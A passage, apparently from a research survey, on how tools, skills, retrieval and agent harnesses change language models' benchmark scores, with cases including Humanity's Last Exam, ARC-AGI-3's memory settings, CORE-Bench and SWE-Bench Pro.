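Retrieved text can also give a model instructions for doing a job. The clearest example is skills, which are folders of instructions that a harness loads on request. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, the 16.6-point gain mentioned earlier. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and scripts checked the results.

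One task was to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and the program functions that carry it out, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The method was very likely already in the models' training data, but the skill identified it as the right one for this task and supplied the details needed to apply it.

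Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), the two fields where models have had the most training. Some weaker models with skills beat stronger ones without them. For example, MiniMax M2.7 scored 34.9% with skills, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without them.

The average gain probably overstates what skills add in ordinary use. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which having a skill made no measurable difference, so they partly selected for a gain. They also chose high-quality skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their scale, against 6.2 for publicly available skills in general. The skills were also matched to the tasks in advance. *SkillBuffBench* proposes a more realistic test in which the agent has to pick from whatever library is installed.

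Models scored lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills at all. In three pairings of model and harness, one session wrote the skills and a fresh session then attempted the task. Pass rates fell by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. This does not prove that the written advice was bad, because in 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined from two of the pairings, the agent never opened the new skills. Unopened files can hardly explain a fall of 11 points, so something else about the set-up must also have lowered the scores. In the third pairing, writing the skills sometimes took effort away from the task.

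Short and medium-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the longest added 0.7, though only five tasks had skills that long. Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so they cannot say exactly which part of a good skill improves the results.

### When the documents do not help

A search can return text that is on the right topic but does not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated these cases by asking whether the retrieved text was enough to support a definite answer. On one standard set of multi-step questions, the text was insufficient 55.4% of the time. Models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly across the tests, by combining the text with information from their training or by guessing well. But they also declined to answer less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined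 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it, and some of the additional answers were wrong. Kale found something similar in newer models, which overstated their confidence more with search switched on.

Misleading passages can make a model less accurate than it would be with no documents at all. One experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus store and left the misleading ones. Six models solved an average of 26.1% of the questions from memory, but only 6.2% when they searched this store. Real search engines rarely return results this misleading, but the models often failed to keep correct answers they could give from memory.

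Even ordinary search overturns some correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search on 681 of Kale's older questions. Search had a large net benefit, correcting 295 of the 438 answers the model would otherwise have got wrong, but it also made wrong 33 of the 243 (nearly one in seven) that the model would have got right. For the other three models, the published counts do not match the accuracy figures.

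Models also fail to read what they find. Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's lightest model of that generation, whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing the company's website, although Chriss had been replaced five months earlier. Across the seven set-ups with fixed search results, 6.4% of answers based only on the short extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

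Harder questions might explain part of that difference, so the researchers also put the right page directly into the prompt. On 50 claims about sports, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was in the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 16 errors to 8 on 49 claims. In the cases that still failed, measurements inside the model showed that the page increased support for the player's new club, but the old club overtook it in the final layers.

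Studies disagree about which step fails most often. Kale attributed only 7% to 17% of failed searches to misuse of good evidence, and the rest to badly worded queries and poor sources. In the longer BrowseComp-Plus searches, models used fewer than a third of the supporting documents within three steps of retrieving them. Kale's questions needed a single fact, which is easier to recognise than one clue among many.

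These failures also occur in commercial products for legal research. Sellers of legal software had advertised retrieval as a way to eliminate or avoid hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval, with questions and methods they had fixed in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 alone, but still did so on 17% to 33% of questions.

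Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested its Practical Law tool instead of its Westlaw tool, which is meant for researching case law. The researchers then got access to the Westlaw tool and added it, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three. Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations, not the correctness of every answer. A link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it, so a lawyer still has to read the case.

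## Experiments that switch tools on and off

When developers release a model, they often test it on the same questions with and without tools. The weights are the same in both runs, so the difference between the scores estimates how much the tools add to that model on that test.

The most widely reported pairs of scores come from Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 5, describes a typical set-up. The model could only reason in one run, and could also search the web, open pages and run code in the other. It scored 56.3% without tools and 64.7% with them.

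### Points gained and errors removed

A gain of 8.4 points is hard to compare with gains from other starting scores. A model that goes from 40% to 45% has eliminated one in twelve of its errors, while a model that goes from 90% to 95% has eliminated half. If a is the score without tools and b the score with them, the share of errors removed is

(b − a) / (100 − a)

With tools, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 64.7%, up from 56.8% without them, which is 18% fewer errors (7.9 / 43.2). DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 rose from 42.7% to 60.0%, or 30% fewer errors (17.3 / 57.3). These are net reductions, because tools also turn some correct answers into wrong ones, as search did in Kale's experiment.

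The table lists twelve pairs of scores, ordered by the score without tools. The scores for the two Claude Opus models come from Anthropic's document. R&D World (2026) collected those for GPT-5.5 and the Mythos models from their developers. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* reproduces DeepSeek's own comparison with other Chinese models, and the software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's launch figures for Claude Fable 5.1.

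| Model | Without tools | With tools | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (preview) | 34.8% | 45.1% | 10.3 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 37.7% | 48.2% | 10.5 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8% | 51.5% | 13.7 | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5% | 54.7% | 14.2 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |
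| Kimi K3 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 19% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Stronger models gain fewer points. The seven models that score below 45% gain 12.8 points on average, and the other five gain 6.8. This is partly because stronger models have fewer errors to correct. As a share of errors, the average gains are much closer, at 21% and 16%.

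Even the remaining gap may have little to do with strength. The five stronger models are all from Anthropic, and the other seven are from other companies, whose tools and token limits may differ. Among DeepSeek's four models the pattern is reversed, and tools remove a larger share of errors from the models that do better without them. Between its preview and the August version, V4-Pro improved by 5.0 points without tools and by 11.8 with them. DeepSeek may have trained the later version more on tool use or given it better tools, but according to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, its model card does not detail the tool set.

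Claude Fable 5 gained 6.0, 7.4 and 9.7 points from tools in three published pairs of scores with and without them, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. Refusals may explain some of the variation. Fable 5 has safeguards that block certain topics, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it refused 9% of the exam's questions in an outside test. A tester can mark those questions wrong or pass them to another model, and the choice affects the scores.

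Anthropic's newest models all score about 65% on the exam with tools, but higher scores are possible. LLM Reference lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, at 70.0% with tools.

### From almost no help to necessity

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with and without tools on several other kinds of work. On ArXivMath, a set of problems from recent mathematics research papers, it scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them. The test had 49 problems and four attempts at each, so the difference was one more correct answer in 196 attempts. Opus 5 also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools.

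Tools also added little on GDP.pdf, where the model answers questions about professional documents such as insurance policies and dosage tables. They raised the score from 83.4% to 85.5%, removing 13% of the errors.

Tools made far more difference on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps. Opus 5 scored 29.6% when it could only look at the image and 83.0% when it could also crop the image and analyse it with code, a 76% reduction in errors.

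A model's performance without tools does not always predict how well it will use them. In BenchCAD, a model sees pictures of an industrial part and writes a program to reproduce the part's shape. The score is the overlap between the original shape and the reproduction, from 0 to 1. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 0.366 and Mythos 5 scored 0.378. With tools that let them inspect images and check their own results, Opus 5 scored 0.821 and Mythos 5 scored 0.678.

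Some work is impossible without tools. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent operates a live computer by mouse and keyboard, taking up to 500 actions per task. Opus 5 completed 70.6% of the tasks, and a model that cannot click or type would complete none. The choice of model also matters, since Opus 4.8 completed only 55.7%. When a task needs both a capable model and a tool, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

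These results also allow a rough comparison between adding tools and changing the model. Anthropic released Opus 5 eight weeks after Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, giving Opus 4.8 tools added 8.1 points, while switching to Opus 5, with no tools on either model, added 6.5. On Chartography, tools added 58.0 points and the newer model added 12.6, about a fifth as much.

### Answers already on the web

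A model with web access might find the exam's answers instead of working them out. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, along with papers and blog posts that discuss it. Developers therefore use blocklists, which prevent the model from searching or opening certain sites. For example, when Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1, it blocked four sites, including Hugging Face and Kaggle.

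A blocklist can't cover every page that quotes a question, so Anthropic also had Opus 4.8 read the full record of every Opus 5 run with tools. Anthropic marked an answer wrong if the run appeared to have retrieved it from a source about the exam and a further check confirmed this. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) improved its detection after publication and found three more cases, which lowered the score only from 53.1% to 53.0%.

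This correction can also go slightly too far, because the model might have solved some of those questions without the leaked answer. Exam answers can also leak into a model's training data, which makes its score without tools too high and the tools seem to add less than they do.

Zoom found no mention of such filtering for the DeepSeek-V4-Pro preview or GLM-5.2. Their developers may still have used it, but leaked answers could account for some of the models' gains. Zoom also lists GLM-5.2's score under the 2,158 questions without images, on which models generally do better than on the full exam.

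### Unequal budgets

Models tested with tools often get more tokens as well. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens in total in its run with tools, with compaction every 50,000 tokens. The run without tools had no such extension, so some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from the extra tokens rather than the tools.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, with a limit of 1 million tokens in both runs and no compaction. Tools added 5.5 points. This gain was smaller than Mythos Preview's mainly because Mythos 5 did better without tools, while the two models' scores with tools were almost the same (64.5% for Mythos 5 and 64.7% for Mythos Preview). We therefore can't tell from the two results how much the larger budget had helped.

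Equal limits do not guarantee equal effort either. Web pages that the model reads count towards the limit, so a run with tools may have fewer tokens left for reasoning. A run without tools may stop long before it reaches the limit. A better method is to vary the model's effort level and compare scores at the same cost. Anthropic did this for Chartography and BenchCAD. Opus 5 scored much higher with tools at the same cost or less, so extra spending cannot explain the gain on those two tests.

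### Teaching a model to use Python

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that offering a model a tool can lower its score, whereas the proofs about tools assume that a model can ignore a tool it does not need. The paper tested Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open model trained to reason at length before it answers, on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition math problems. The model scored 66.0% in text alone and 58.0% with access to Python, even though it made almost no calls to Python. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 54.3% to 50.3%.

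When the model did use the tool, it often did so too late. In one problem about counting patterns, it first calculated a total of 75.625 without the tool, although a count must be a whole number. It then ran a single program that made the same mistaken assumptions. The program rounded the result down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer instead of the correct 88.

Cheng and colleagues tried to teach these models to use Python throughout their reasoning without losing their ability to work in text. The models first learned from solutions written by a stronger "teacher" model. Two possible teachers were about equally accurate but used Python differently. GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of code that built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote long, self-contained programs. The 4B model learned better from the short pieces, which are easier for a small model to write correctly.

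The researchers then kept problems that the teacher solved much more often with Python than without it. They also had to mix in solutions written entirely in text, because training only on solutions with code lowered the 4B model's score on BeyondAIME without tools from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model had begun to write programs it could not run and make up their output, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. Adding text solutions raised the score to 49.0%. Finally, the researchers removed solutions longer than 16,000 tokens, because these seemed to teach the model to imitate their length.

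The length of this training mattered too. At first the models called Python often, but the calls were mostly unhelpful and scores fell. With more training the calls became useful, but eventually the models began to copy the teacher's quirks. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of the 30B model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the examples. Only the 8-pass version remained stable during the next stage, reinforcement learning.

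In that stage, the models attempted new problems of olympiad difficulty and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The researchers did not reward Python calls, because that might have taught the models to make pointless ones. Training collapsed when the researchers reused each batch of attempts for several updates, so they updated the model only on attempts it had just made.

The effect of the successive choices on the 4B model can be seen in its scores on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with Python available:

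| Training | Score with Python |
|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| Teacher's solutions to randomly chosen problems | 69.6% |
| Solutions to problems where Python helps | 75.0% |
| The same, mixed with text-only solutions | 78.3% |
| Mixed solutions of at most 16,000 tokens | 82.5% |
| Finished model, after reinforcement learning | 86.7% |

Imitating the teacher had much less effect on the harder BeyondAIME. The same choices of examples raised the 4B model's score with Python only from 50.3% to 53.3%, while the finished model reached 71.3%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from reinforcement learning.

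For the 30B model on BeyondAIME, there are scores for all four combinations of training and tool:

| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| After training | 71.0% | 82.5% |

Python lowered the model's score by 8.0 points before the extra training and raised it by 11.5 points afterwards. The training raised the text-only score by 5.0 points and the score with Python by 24.5. Testing only the original weights would have suggested that Python was harmful. If the training counts as an addition to the base model, the total gain over the original text-only model is 16.5 points.

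The finished 30B model's results also show how much a gain in points depends on the starting score. On the 2025 AIME, Python raised the score from 89.2% to 99.2%. The model attempted each of the 30 problems eight times, so its wrong answers fell from 26 to 2 out of 240, a reduction of more than 90%. On BeyondAIME, Python added slightly more points, 11.5, but removed only 40% of the errors. On APEX 2025, a collection of olympiad problems too hard for most open models, it raised the score from 0.0% to 16.7%.

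With Python, the 30B model scored 82.5% on BeyondAIME, beating a text-only Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, which scored 71.8%. In its successful solutions, the 30B model used code more often to explore a problem than to do arithmetic. For example, it computed small cases to find a pattern or searched through many possible arrangements.

The same recipe also helped GLM-4.7-Flash, which could already use tools. Its score on BeyondAIME with Python rose from 76.0% to 81.0%. Developers can therefore increase the benefit of an existing tool by training a model to use it better.

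## The ARC-AGI-3 case: the same model with and without its memory

Search and Python help a model with particular steps of a task. In a long task, the model also depends on how much of its earlier work the harness keeps. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark had badly underestimated one of its models by discarding the model's earlier work. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, has since published scores for the same model in two harnesses that differ mainly in what they keep.

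### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple video games that are new to the player. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and controls limited to at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experiment. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level.

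There are 25 public games, 55 "Semi-Private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. If that median is 10 and the agent takes 20, it scores 25%. Only actions in the game count, so longer reasoning doesn't lower the score.

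Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, and the weights add up to 21. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 28.6%. If it needed twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score only 7.1%. Forgetting therefore lowers the score, because the agent wastes actions relearning the rules and may never reach the levels with the most weight.

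When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the Semi-Private games.

### What the Standard harness discards

ARC Prize produced those scores with a minimal set-up that it now calls the Standard harness. Every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. Before each action, the harness sends the model the earlier screens and the model's visible replies, but not the private reasoning that current models write before they reply. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history holds about 40 past screens at most, while a single game can take more than 200 actions. To keep an idea available, the model has to write it in a reply and repeat it before that reply is dropped.

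OpenAI investigated after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Semi-Private games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, reports that the model had to work out the game again at every move because it could see its past actions but not the reasons for them. Bigio and Sanders built a harness with two features that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning in the context window from one action to the next, and compaction, which they used instead of dropping old turns.

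On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It reasoned less before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the whole game. OpenAI estimates from the official play logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

The gain came from the harness alone, but OpenAI changed both settings together, so we can't tell from its result how much each contributed. OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, so the Standard harness removed something the model had learned to work with. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, the Qwen models received a tool they had not yet learned to use well.

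The sound comparison uses scores from the same games and shows a gain of 25 points. News reports often describe a jump from 7.8% to 38.3%, nearly five times the score, but the 7.8% comes from the Semi-Private games and the 38.3% from the public ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts both figures beside Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is also a Semi-Private score. ARC Prize's technical report calls the public games easier than the Semi-Private ones, while its current testing policy calls them harder.

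### A better model and a better harness

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize tested it on the Semi-Private games with both kinds of harness. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's maker has built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

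| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (public games), 7.8% (Semi-Private games) | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Semi-Private games) | 99.9% (Semi-Private games) |

Both the model and the harness made a large difference. On the Semi-Private games, replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added 54.9 points, and giving Astra the fuller harness added another 37.2.

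Those figures do not show how much the harness and the model each contributed, because the split depends on which is changed first, and Sol's Semi-Private score with the fuller harness is missing. If the fuller harness had raised Sol's Semi-Private score in the same proportion as its public score, it would have gone from 7.8% to about 22%. Changing the harness first would then have added about 15 points, and changing the model afterwards would have added 77.

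OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote saying that Astra's run changed two settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that the site's launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair. Even the like-for-like comparison may not be exact, because ARC Prize changed the wording of the Standard prompt sometime between April and September, and the later version more clearly invites the model to write down information to remember.

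The harness effect also depended on how much Astra reasoned. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter, a difference of 80.5 points. At maximum effort, the difference was 35.9 points. More reasoning made up for some of the missing memory, but the maximum-effort run cost more with the Standard harness ($26,098) than with the adapter ($17,332).

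Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. If the model writes no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter has none to retain, so the gain must come from compaction or other differences between the harnesses.

Better models had already raised scores substantially with the Standard harness alone. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, four months after Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%. Anthropic did not explain the improvement, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests targeted training as a plausible cause. If developers now train models on similar puzzles, some of the gain comes from practice at this type of game.

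The best models have since come close to a perfect score on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November 2026. The list does not name the harness, though its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score. ARC Prize says it does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

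### Facts that a model cannot look up again

Losing old text does not always hurt an agent. A coding agent that forgets a file's contents can open the file again. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested whether losing text does less damage when the agent can recover it.

The experiment tested GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model from OpenAI, on short artificial tasks. At one step the model learned a fact, and many routine steps later it had to pick that fact from ten options. In half of the tasks it could look the fact up again. The harness kept either the full history or only the most recent 24,000 tokens.

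With the full history, Luna was right in all 200 tasks of each kind. With the shortened history, it was right in all 200 tasks that allowed a lookup, because it looked the fact up again. When it could not look the fact up, it was right in only 15 of 200, slightly fewer than the 20 expected from guessing. Dropping old text thus lowered accuracy by 92.5 percentage points when the fact was unrecoverable, and not at all when Luna could look it up. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, showed the same pattern, with 200 correct answers when it could look the fact up and none when it could not, because it declined to choose an option rather than guess.

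The failures are unsurprising, since the model no longer had access to the facts it needed. Losing the same text did not reduce accuracy when a lookup was possible. However, Luna's runs with the shortened history cost about three to four times as much, despite using fewer tokens, because dropping the oldest turns changes the beginning of the prompt and prevents the provider from reusing stored computation.

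Inviting Luna to write notes raised its score on the unrecoverable facts from 7.5% to 28.5%. With a harness that also summarised old turns, Luna retained its own conclusions far more reliably than details it had only seen, scoring 92% on facts it had worked out from clues and 43% on facts the task had displayed. An experimental Codex feature, which OpenAI announced together with Astra, lets the model search earlier context windows as well as keep notes, so it can still find details missing from a summary.

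In ARC-AGI-3, the model works out the rules of a game from clues. It can sometimes rediscover forgotten rules by repeating an experiment, but every repeat uses up actions and lowers the score.

### Splitting the gap into parts

Lencevicius then tried to find out which part of the Provider Adapter is responsible for the higher scores on the games themselves. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and moved from one official harness to the other in steps. The scores were these:

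| Harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 18.1 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summaries and retained reasoning, no invitation | 100.0 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

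The whole gap is 62.6 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them recovered 86% of it, without retaining any private reasoning. Removing the invitation to write notes lowered the score by 43% of the gap, and adding retained reasoning then raised it by 57% of the gap. These shares add up to 100% only because one is negative, so the 86% and 57% are not separate parts of the benefit. Notes and retained reasoning seem to serve partly the same purpose, but Lencevicius did not test a harness with both.

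The effect also varied greatly from game to game. The model got a perfect score on SB26 with every harness that included summaries. With those same harnesses, it cleared only two of the six levels on R11L, so its difficulty there was probably something other than memory.

The exact shares are not reliable. They come from one model and a single counted run for each score, on games chosen partly because the published gap between the harnesses was at least 20 points. Two Standard runs of FT09 scored 58.2 and 18.1, a difference of 40 points with the same model and harness. An earlier FT09 run with summaries and no invitation had scored 71.4 before empty summaries caused it to fail. Lencevicius raised the length limit for summaries and replaced that run with one that scored 18.1. Counting the earlier run would lower the share for retained reasoning from 57% to 35%.

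ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games fit the memory explanation. In the first two levels of each game, the model cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached with the Standard harness (83%) and 47 of the 50 it reached with the Provider Adapter (94%). From the fourth level on, it cleared 15 of 26 with the Standard harness (58%) and 63 of 75 with the adapter (84%). It finished nine games with the adapter and none without it. Lencevicius warns that the percentages largely reflect where each run stopped, so they cannot prove that the adapter's advantage grows during a game.

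Dropping old turns can also work if the harness saves the important conclusions elsewhere. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first prize of its mid-year competition to "The Duck", a harness around a small Qwen model that constantly discards its oldest messages. Lencevicius notes that The Duck carries forward a structured note about the game's objects, goals and possible actions. Its developers credit most of their gains to a better base model and to using images, and found that their hand-designed tools made the results worse.

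### The dispute over a fair test

ARC Prize chose a minimal harness to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. If people who know the games write the harness, the score partly reflects their intelligence. To illustrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also argued that its human testers succeed without training, advice or tools, and that a future AGI should not need special help either.

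Before launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With Duke University's harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that tailored harnesses do not carry over from games their designers have seen to new ones. These scores are weak evidence for that, since neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with. They do show that the model could read the screen and play through the ordinary interface, and that the same harness can help the model solve one game and be useless on another. Teams have since built far more elaborate harnesses for these games. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with one from Nvidia, and others, such as Prime Agent, carry memories and skills from one attempt to the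 next.

OpenAI was defending a different kind of software, retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about the games and which any developer using OpenAI's models can turn on. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should choose the settings that customers use. The Decoder also describes a question about equal treatment, namely whether ARC Prize had connected OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

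François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. He said that harnesses designed for the benchmark remain barred, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", and asked that testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes the Standard and Provider Adapter results separately. It keeps the Standard harness because a single interface makes companies easier to compare and it still believes an AGI should succeed under those conditions.

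The comparison with people favours OpenAI's position on retained reasoning, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier and the model in the Standard harness could not. But deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and the Standard harness tests it. Astra did comparatively well there partly by inventing a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans.

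The disagreement also affects any estimate of how much harnesses add, because the estimate depends on the baseline. Astra's 37.2-point difference is a gain from memory if the baseline is the Standard harness, but a loss caused by an unusually restrictive test if the baseline is the conditions in which OpenAI trains and sells the model.

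## Comparisons of many models in many harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from one benchmark and one unusually restrictive harness. To measure the effect of harnesses more generally, researchers have run many models in several harnesses each. Some conclude that the harness matters more than the model, and others that it matters far less. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, harnesses and tasks they chose. The same model can gain a lot from a new harness on one test and nothing on another.

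### The same harness, opposite results

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives a paper's code and data, and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that tests many models under common conditions, had built its own harness, CORE-Agent, for this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent. After the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Claude Code did far better, the team checked and found that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code.

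The team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, also describes grading errors that Carlini had found, such as the rejection of some correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Correcting the errors and dropping one impossible task raised the score to 95%. The harness therefore accounts for 36 of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, and the grading changes account for the other 17.

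The same change of harness affected other Claude models quite differently. These scores all use the original grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |

Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code.

In February 2026, the nonprofit METR found no advantage for Claude Code over ReAct, METR's own simple harness, which runs only the basic agent loop. It compared Opus 4.5's time horizon in each harness, meaning the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR then resampled the results many times to see how much the outcome depended on chance, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie. METR also compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe,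 a more elaborate METR harness in which, before every action, one sub-agent gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which is not a significant difference.

Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed METR's result, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain it. A more likely reason is that companies design products like Claude Code and Codex for a person who checks in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply.

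The HAL team suggested two reasons for the jump on CORE-Bench. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back a stronger one. METR's result fits the second explanation better, since tuning should also have given Claude Code an edge over ReAct. However, METR used different tasks, so its result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

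The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) found yet another pattern on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Codex and in Terminus-2, a harness that offers the model only a command line:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
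| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The smallest model gained the most, and the largest model's lead over the smallest shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6. Claude Opus 4.6 did not seem to need Anthropic's own harness on this test. It scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 led by 4.3 points in the companies' own published figures.

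### Splitting a score into parts

A formula can separate the influence of the model from that of the harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score as

y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

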